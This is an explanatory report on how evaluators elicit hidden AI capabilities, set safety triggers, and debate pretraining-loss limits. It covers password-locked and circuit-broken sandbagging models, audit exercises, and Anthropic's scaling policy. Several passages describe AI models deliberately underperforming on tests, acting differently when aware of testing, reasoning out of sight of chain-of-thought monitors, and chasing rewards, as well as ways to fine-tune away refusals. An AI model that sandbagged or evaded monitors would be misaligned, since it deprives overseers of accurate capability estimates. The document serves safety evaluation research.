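*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) compares five scaffolds within one family of models, on cases that test compliance with banking rules. The choice of scaffold clearly affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results but had no detectable effect on those of its successor, V4.1-Flash. However, the difference in scaffold effects between models was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). In Liu and Han's coding tests, V4.1-Flash was the model with the 14-point difference.

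A gap measured in points also shrinks as scores approach 100%, even if scaffolds remain just as useful. In Liu and Han's larger set of tasks, the best scaffold beat the worst by 9 points for Qwen3.8-27B (79.3% against 70.1%) and by 2 points for Opus 5.5 (95.1% against 93.1%), but it had about 30% fewer failures for both models. The smaller gap in points therefore does not show that the choice of scaffold matters less for Opus 5.5. The results also do not show that it matters equally for both models, because the 2-point difference could be chance.

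By spring 2026, Greenblatt thought that scaffolds were becoming more important for large tasks, roughly those that would fill at least a third of a model's context window. He had built a system that divided projects among many agents, and estimated that it had done 3 to 12 months' worth of human work on software projects, with low code quality and occasional guidance from him. This is compatible with his earlier view, because the gap on tasks of a given size may shrink with each new model even as models become able to attempt larger projects, which depend more on how a scaffold divides and checks the work. The coding comparisons could not have detected such an effect because their tasks were too small. Vats and Golev stopped every attempt after 15 minutes, and nearly all of Liu and Han's hardest tasks would take a person between one and four hours.

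## Models with deliberately hidden abilities

Comparing two scaffolds shows which one gets more out of a model, but both may miss the same ability. Evaluators normally can't tell how much they missed, because their only evidence of a model's true level is the best score anyone has got from it. Some researchers therefore deliberately hide an ability in a test model. They know the model's true level, so they can measure how much of it each elicitation technique recovers.

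### Locking an ability behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. They trained a capable model on problems paired with good answers if the password was present and a much weaker model's answers if it wasn't. After training, the model imitates the weaker one for anyone who doesn't know the password.

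An elicitation technique then has to restore the good performance without using the password. If the model scores *w* without the password, *s* with it and *e* after elicitation, the share of hidden performance recovered is

$$R=\frac{e-w}{s-w}$$

A model that scores 30% when locked, 80% with the password and 70% after elicitation has given up 80% of what it was hiding.

The password must not help with the task itself. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary isn't, because the dictionary supplies the ability.

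The tests covered code writing, maths, explaining bugs in code, and multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than that model but often far below its true level. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version, so its low scores are weaker evidence that it lacked those abilities.

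An evaluator who has no demonstrations can use reinforcement learning, which only requires someone to recognise a right answer. It recovered most of the hidden performance when the locked model already got some answers right, but much less when the model was so bad at maths that there was rarely a right answer to reward.

### The Elicitation Game

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared more techniques in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), using ordinary password-locked models and a new type that they expected to be harder to unlock. They made the new type by applying circuit-breaking to a locked model. This method trains the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing.

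The models answered multiple-choice questions and wrote code. The team tried to recover the hidden abilities with prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. On the multiple-choice questions, prompting worked on both types of model and steering failed. On the coding task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques seemed to help, and the team recommended fine-tuning wherever an evaluator has the access.

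Later teams retested these models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of four versions based on Mistral, an open-weight model. "Sandbagging" means deliberately underperforming on a test. The "instruct" versions started from a model already trained to follow instructions.

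| Technique | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's answer for it | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
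| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |

Prompting clearly beat fine-tuning on the password-locked models, which seems to contradict the advice to fine-tune. But Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) built eleven password-locked models of their own for *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the hidden performance. (Above 100%, the model did better than it had with the password.) The number of demonstrations may explain much of the difference, since Niyigaba and colleagues used few, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. Results on the password-locked base model also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points when all weights were trained.

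Retests also gave conflicting results for circuit-breaking. Fine-tuning reached 58% accuracy on one circuit-broken model in the table, but when Le and colleagues built their own, no technique, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of its hidden performance. The password restored nearly all of it, so the ability was still there. A technique's success evidently depends on how well the particular model was locked.

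Le and colleagues also found that steering can work if done differently. Steering usually adds a fixed amount to the model's internal activity in some direction. They instead measured how strongly the activity *h* points along a direction *v* when the model answers honestly, and set it to that value, *t*:

$$h\;\mapsto\;h-(h^{\top}v)\,v+t\,v$$

This recovered 94–101% on their eleven password-locked models. It also recovered 99% and 94% on the two password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, but only 44% on one based on Google's Gemma.

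In the model studied most closely, accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 60% of the way from its locked to its unlocked level, and then rose steeply. Weaker steering would not have revealed the hidden ability. An evaluator who gradually strengthens a technique and sees no improvement could therefore stop just before a large improvement would appear.

### Why fine-tuning finds what prompts miss

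An evaluator can try only so many prompts, and a password-locked model may answer all of them badly because none contains the password. Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Training on good demonstrations penalises weak answers, and the easiest way to reduce that penalty may be to remove the habit of answering badly. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that this should take few examples, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule to learn.

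*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run by AISI, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and asked a second team to find those two. The second team could at first use prompts, transcripts and probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It judged only one model correctly. It also concluded that only one model, Cedar, was fit to deploy, but Cedar was hiding abilities on several tests.

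Cedar was a 70-billion-parameter model trained to imitate one with 8 billion parameters, so its mistakes looked like those of an honest weak model. The testers tried many prompts, but the prompts raised Cedar's scores less than they raised some honest models' scores. In the second phase, the testers fine-tuned Cedar on a single correct demonstration from a test, which recovered all of its hidden performance on that test.

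The other model, Oak, hid its ability only on capture-the-flag hacking tasks. Training it on other tasks did not raise its hacking score. The testers ran out of time before they could train it on a hacking demonstration, but when researchers did so after the exercise, the score rose by 35 percentage points.

With the password, Oak's score rose by only 13 points. Fine-tuning therefore either taught Oak something new or drew out an ability that the password did not reach. Teaching clearly caused the gain in a tic-tac-toe test, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. An honest model also gained 10 points on difficult science questions.

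Whether this is a problem depends on whether users can fine-tune the model. If they can, they can get the same gain, so the higher score is the relevant one. If they can only send prompts, that score may overstate what they could achieve. Taylor and colleagues recommend training models on the test task before measuring them, since this removes underperformance without anyone having to prove it was deliberate.

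### How far a locked model resembles an ordinary one

Ordinary elicitation gaps often have causes other than deliberate hiding. Models scored badly on ARC-AGI-3 because the scaffold deleted their reasoning, and in AISI's hacking tests they ran out of tokens. A locked model has neither problem, and the right prompt restores its ability at once. Greenblatt and colleagues say that locked models test only whether a technique finds abilities that some prompt could reach, and may not show what better tools or extensive further training would add. *The Elicitation Game* therefore can't be used to estimate how much a new scaffold will improve a model.

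Locked models are probably also too easy to unlock by fine-tuning, because their makers had usually just trained them to perform the task well when given the password. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models that were locked from the start rather than afterwards. These needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but still not many.

In a real test, a competent evaluator would also be suspicious of some locked models. In the largest model that Le and colleagues tested, the password raised accuracy by 98 percentage points, so the locked model got at most 2% of questions right. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so a model that scores 2% must be using its knowledge to avoid the right answer. Cedar is a better stand-in for a model that really lacks an ability.

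Whether a hidden ability can be recovered also depends on how the model came to hide it. Le and colleagues tried to unlock fine-tuned models by steering them with a direction found in models that were only prompted to answer badly, and recovered almost nothing. They also used reinforcement learning to train models to underperform whenever they seemed to be in a test. Steering these models recovered 95–101% of the hidden performance when the answer was a single letter. When the models wrote freely, steering failed in three of four cases unless it also damaged their writing.

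None of the locked models had to work out when to underperform. A model that did might be easier to catch, because its written reasoning could reveal that it was underperforming on purpose, or harder to catch, because it could adapt to the evaluator's methods. If a technique can't unlock a simple password-locked model, there is little reason to trust it on other models. But unlocking one doesn't show that the technique would work on a model that hid an ability for its own reasons.

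### OpenAI's test of its own open-weight model

Fine-tuning can also show what other people might do with a model after its release. OpenAI tried this before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. In its standard evaluations, the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, had not reached OpenAI's "High" level in any of the areas the company tracks. OpenAI then tested whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach that level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. For biology, "High" means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

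In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker modifying an open-weight model. They assumed the attacker was a technically skilled group that had millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods to train the model to stop refusing requests and then to do as well as possible on biology or hacking tasks.

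The team mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a model that OpenAI offered only through its own services and had judged to be below "High". If gpt-oss stayed below o3, it was presumably below "High" as well. The team also compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see whether releasing gpt-oss would give attackers anything new.

Fine-tuning raised the biology scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. On one long-answer test, the released version scored zero because it declined every question, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The fine-tuned version scored slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the others, and about equal to o3 on tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio.

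Hacking scores hardly changed. The model had never refused those tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management or giving up early. Techniques such as choosing the best of several proposed actions added no more than four percentage points. AISI likewise observed that larger budgets rarely changed results until late 2025. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but an intruder on a live network would risk being noticed.

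Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but did not substantially advance them. Their conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They had not fine-tuned the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. They also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could together reach a dangerous level.

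OpenAI's estimate of the worst case may still be too low. It used little training data and simple scaffolds, and an attacker could continue pretraining the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had asked only for changes it could make within 14 working days, a limit that attackers don't have.

Few developers seem to have followed the example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, an August 2026 review, identified no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) called such tests a necessary step. OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss also can't be extended to later, stronger open models.

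### What changes when the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see or control what people do with the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a provider can detect and stop harmful fine-tuning on its own service, but not on downloaded weights.

Anyone with the weights can also modify the model and publish the result. Public repositories already hold millions of models, many of them variants of a few originals. The developer's evaluation covers only the original, and nobody has to test a variant before using it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasizes precautions before release because the release can't be undone.

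The developer would have to estimate in advance what the whole research community might achieve with the model over several years. Redwood Research considers this probably impossible for any team of testers. Developers can forecast improvements, but if the forecast is wrong, they can't act after release.

### When failure supports a claim of inability

An evaluator who claims that a model can't do something has to say who will be using it. Redwood Research compares the testers with the people they stand in for. A hundred full-time testers might well be more numerous and more skilled than all the lone terrorists likely to misuse a model. Their failure would therefore be good evidence that those terrorists would fail too, but much weaker evidence that a government with thousands of specialists would.

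The testers should also have at least as much access as these users. If users can fine-tune the model, the testers must too, with a comparable computing budget. A model's failure is more informative when testers use a version that doesn't refuse, generous token limits and good scaffolds. OpenAI's study met much of this standard for the attacker it described, because few outsiders had training methods as good as OpenAI's, but its simple scaffolds were a weakness.

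Fine-tuning removes underperformance only if the training covers it. Redwood Research gives the example of an evaluator who randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one task and that task is in the test half, the training doesn't cover the underperformance. Oak's selective hiding had the same effect.

The evaluator must also be able to recognise or demonstrate good work. This gets harder as models overtake their testers, because human demonstrations may then teach a model to perform worse than it could. Even a model that is weaker than people overall may do best with methods they wouldn't choose. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Reinforcement learning lets a model find its own methods, but it can't reward the model's best approach if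 the model never tries it.

Evaluators can use locked models to check their own testing procedure. Before reporting that a model lacks an ability, they can run the same procedure on a model in which someone else has hidden that ability. If they fail to find it there, their failure to find it in the original model is weak evidence that it is absent. Using several kinds of lock makes this a better check, because the techniques performed so differently on password-locked and circuit-broken models.

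Even a thorough test supports the claim only for a limited time. Redwood Research suggests treating a model on a secure server as fixed for a period and repeating the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve. The evaluator must also argue that the test tasks resemble the real danger. Most of the biology tests in OpenAI's study were harmless substitutes for steps an attacker might find difficult, so a low score is reassuring only if the attacker couldn't get past those steps some other way.

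## Pretraining loss as a proposed limit on AI development

Scores on capability tests depend on prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, doesn't depend on scaffolds or thinking time, and a developer can calculate it before post-training begins. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss to help set common limits on AI development. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that loss is useful but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

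### Loss and perplexity

A pretrained model gives a probability to every token that might come next. To calculate the loss, a developer runs the model on text it has not seen, takes the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{L}$$

Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. These multiply to 0.04, so the loss is −ln(0.04)/4, or about 0.80. The perplexity is e raised to the loss, or about 2.24, which is why loss is also called "log-perplexity". On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.24 equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

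OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76, only 0.15 below GPT-4, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

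Most of the improvement in pretraining loss is recent. METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that this acceleration might be a measurement artefact, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. The blog's author doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small sample of code.

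### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text. He expects more "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be and thinks current tests may not cover them. He also expects that models will become more aware of when they are being tested and that current methods of auditing their behaviour will work less well.

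He therefore wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. After the first limit, the industry would set further ones in the same way. OpenAI employees said afterwards that this was not yet a specific proposal.

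A limit near that range would soon matter. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in

$$\frac{0.732-0.70}{0.156}\approx0.21\text{ years},$$

or about two and a half months, and 0.68 in four months. At the pace of 2022–2025, the same improvements would take about 17 and 28 months.

Loss is useful as a warning signal because it summarises a wide range of abilities in one number and remains informative after models have mastered ordinary benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

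Loss also reflects improvements in training methods that a count of computing operations leaves out. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to identify frontier models. Anthropic used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post.

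*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki himself named. Loss is hard to compare between companies, it doesn't correspond to any particular danger, it leaves out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

### Why companies' losses are not comparable

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a loss of 0.279 and GPT-4o a loss of 0.904, yet Anthropic's capabilities index gives them similar scores, 130 and 127. Each company measured loss on its own code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, explains that only the slopes of the two companies' curves can therefore be compared.

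Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. The loss per token is 0.80 for a model that splits the passage into 150 tokens, but 0.60 for one that splits it into 200. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit.

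Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this part of the problem. The companies would still need a common test set, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could make fairly easily. Until then, even comparing slopes requires care, because spreading the same improvement over more tokens makes the curve look flatter. Percentage changes avoid that distortion, but they don't correct for the difference in test code.

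### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds the company's internal benchmarks to public ones, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. 机器之心 reports these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own scale) | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
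| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, pretraining loss barely changed while the index rose by 22 points. For comparison, Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 6.9 points above its best released one. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI had estimated that reasoning training improves performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect any of that improvement because it is measured before reasoning training starts.

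A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was the more capable model. This is a slightly unfair test of a loss limit, because OpenAI did not train GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. With the same reinforcement learning as o3, GPT-4.5 might have done better than o3, and a limit on pretraining is also meant to restrict capabilities that a model could gain from later training.

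The two measures have also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. When loss began to fall much faster in 2026, the index did not speed up nearly as much, according to METR's analysis. Forecasters therefore can't convert one into the other at a fixed rate.

Loss still tracks capability over larger changes. Between Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic's November internal model, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the index rose from 169.9 to 186.3. Smaller differences in loss are a less reliable guide to capability. An internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower index score (175.8 against 177.4).

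*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that many governments' AI rules assumed progress came from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. It also cited growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching a limit. OpenAI's data support the warning for 2023 to 2025, but the steep fall in 2026 shows that pretraining had not stopped improving for good.

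### How a developer could make loss look worse

Companies usually want good scores, but under a limit on loss they would gain from a bad one. Kaplan lists several ways to raise the loss without weakening the finished model. A developer could change how the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) declines near the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. This would do the developer almost no harm, because neither customers nor staff use the loss figure itself.

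Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a capable model that never writes the letter "Z". If it gives a token a probability of zero, and that token appears in the test text, its loss is infinite. A less obvious version could work too. If one token in every thousand had a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, it would add

$$\frac{-\ln(10^{-100})}{1000}\approx0.23$$

to the average. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then score about 0.93, worse than GPT-4.

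Auditors could look for tricks like this in the training code and data. They could also train the model briefly to recover its predictions, much as fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities from password-locked models. Cases would be harder when a company had an honest reason for the change, such as training models to predict several tokens at once. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most alternatives, unless a company deliberately sabotages it.

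### Whether a limit would push companies toward reinforcement learning

If companies could not lower their loss further, Kaplan expects they would apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper pretrained models. They might also move next-word training into the later stage, where it would not count toward the limit. He thinks this shift could be more dangerous than better pretraining. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. A mistake in how an environment gives rewards can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave, and 机器之心 reports that faulty environments were linked to some recent incidents.

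Kaplan supports the argument with automated alignment audits of four Claude models that went through post-training in the same batch. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, so the models with stronger pretraining did better. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may partly explain its better behaviour. The audits did not compare different amounts of reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model, which would have tested his claim more directly.

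OpenAI is more worried about pretraining, because stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down for monitors to read. It has found that models can complete more tasks without a chain of thought as pretraining loss falls. Kaplan accepts this, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked. But he replies that monitor models will improve too, and judges that limiting only pretraining would be riskier overall.

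A limit would also leave companies free to keep looking for better training methods. Larsen and colleagues warn that these unused methods could leak, or cause a sudden jump in capabilities once someone lifted or broke the limit. They also think post-training alone may be enough to turn current pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build stronger systems despite the limit. They still support the proposal, because even a temporary delay would be useful and companies could add further restrictions later. They would support it more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

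### Measuring before and after post-training

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add later measures. He proposes tracking a model's overall capability after post-training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how involved people remain. Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's would test models before release. He also suggests combining these measures with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait for a period after training a frontier model before using it to develop stronger AI.

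The three Sonnet models show why the later measures are needed. Between June 2024 and February 2025, their loss stayed at 0.279 while their index scores rose by 10.5 points. A trigger set at a loss of 0.27 would not have gone off in that period, but one set at an index score of 135 would have gone off for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

However, the index also has an elicitation gap. Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 132.9 but might have passed 135 with a better scaffold or more tokens. The published comparison is also uneven, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configurations and OpenAI's models in public ones. A score taken after post-training reflects what the developer has trained into the model so far, but not what users may later get from it.

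Kaplan argues that a company could lower its index score only by weakening its product or lying, which auditors would be more likely to catch. But the company could also lower its score without changing the product, by running the tests with a minimal scaffold or a small token budget. An outside evaluator could check for this by repeating the tests with the tools and budgets the company's own engineers use.

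## Anthropic's scaling policy and how far below danger to set a trigger

Because tests often understate what a model can do, a safety trigger has to be set some way below the danger level. Anthropic specified the size of this margin in September 2023 but removed the figure 13 months later, saying the science of evaluation was not mature enough to choose one with confidence.

### The sixfold buffer of 2023

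In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside summary of the policy, notes that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

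Anthropic built some allowance for elicitation into its definition of danger. A model counted as ASL-3 if it already had the dangerous ability, or would gain it from post-training enhancements that cost less than 1% of what its training cost. Anthropic counted only techniques it knew about at the time. The 1% limit was sensible, since most of the fine-tuning in Davidson and colleagues' survey cost less than that.

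The policy also had to cover the time between tests. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing, so it rises fourfold if new methods produce a model as good as one trained the old way with four times the computing. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so the tests would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the danger level.

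Suppose a model becomes dangerous at effective compute *D*, so that the trigger is at *D*/6. A model that just misses the trigger can grow fourfold before its next test, which takes it to

$$4\times\frac{D}{6}=\frac{2D}{3}$$

At that point it is a factor of 1.5 short of danger. That factor had to cover every other error, including weak elicitation at the first test and techniques invented afterwards. Most of the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, so one good new technique could have used up the remaining margin. This reading is pessimistic, because most of those gains applied to a single benchmark and the three-monthly tests might have caught them. Still, the buffer mainly covered larger training runs and left little room for improvements to an existing model. Anthropic wrote that higher safety levels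 might need a more conservative buffer for this reason.

The policy also covered misplaced triggers. If a model set off a test but further analysis showed that it was more than a factor of six from danger, Anthropic would design new tests and update the policy before resuming training. If a model already on sale turned out to be able to pass the tests after all, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the buffer would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary.

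### What went wrong in the first year

Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) includes an October 2024 review of how well the company had followed its own rules. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as chain of thought and choosing the best of several answers. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough guesses.

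Anthropic's review judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team later corrected this, saying that the tests had significantly under-elicited the models. He added that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. That was a fair defence in 2024, but it gets weaker with every new model. Once a model scores close to a threshold, whether it has crossed depends on the size of the elicitation gap.

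The same employee said that Anthropic's staff called the danger level the "red line" and the trigger the "yellow line". They set the yellow line at the score above which they could no longer rule out the danger. For autonomy, the yellow line was a 50% success rate on five tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. This scoring also adds some margin, because a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts at a task would pass it 65% of the time.

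### From a number to an argument

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1% limit. Anthropic would instead argue, for each model, that a threshold was out of reach "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It counted techniques as "widely accessible" if a moderately resourced group could use them without special infrastructure or confidential information. Anthropic said it left headroom in case a customer fine-tuned the model or a thief modified it in the months after testing. It did not say how much headroom, and described such effects as very difficult to estimate.

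The rules on elicitation became more specific. Testers needed enough resources to represent realistic attackers and had to use versions of the model without safety training. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. They also had to forecast informally how much further training and elicitation would raise the scores before the next full round of tests.

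Anthropic's policy required a full round of tests after effective compute rose fourfold or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic used calendar time for the second rule because it had no way to measure those improvements directly. It had lengthened the interval from three months because frequent deadlines left its teams too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods.

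Anthropic still had a concrete margin for one danger, that a model could automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Because this is hard to test, Anthropic tested for an easier ability, completing a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. It reasoned that a model without this ability could not do the researcher's job either. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

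The third version moved further from fixed rules. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly available models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic judges what counts as significant. The reports must include test results, but the policy does not require Anthropic to rerun old tests with newer scaffolds.

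| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to reassess | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Fourfold rise, or six months of accumulated enhancements | Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models |
| Margin for later improvement | Sixfold, in effective compute | Headroom of unstated size | None stated |
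| Elicitation | Close to the best known techniques | Match realistic attackers, with basic fine-tuning as a minimum | No specific rule |
| If the evidence is unclear | Pause and investigate once a test goes off | Act as though the model has crossed the threshold | Discuss the risk in the Risk Report |

One of the remaining thresholds is now much closer to the danger. Anthropic will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, or seems likely to, plausibly because of automation. A threshold based on software tasks lasting a few hours gave far more warning. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that require less demanding safeguards.

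The promise to pause also became conditional. Anthropic now commits to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't yet matched.

### What other companies promise

Anthropic's earlier rules were vague about the margin, but most companies had published less. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria. SaferAI is an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. One criterion was whether a company explains how it allows for post-training enhancements, for instance by stating and justifying a margin for those that arrive after testing. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less, and Anthropic and Microsoft shared the best score of 50%. Anthropic's score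 was for version 2.2 of its policy, which had no numerical buffer. Stelling and colleagues note that the buffer in the first version would have earned Anthropic more credit in another part of the assessment.

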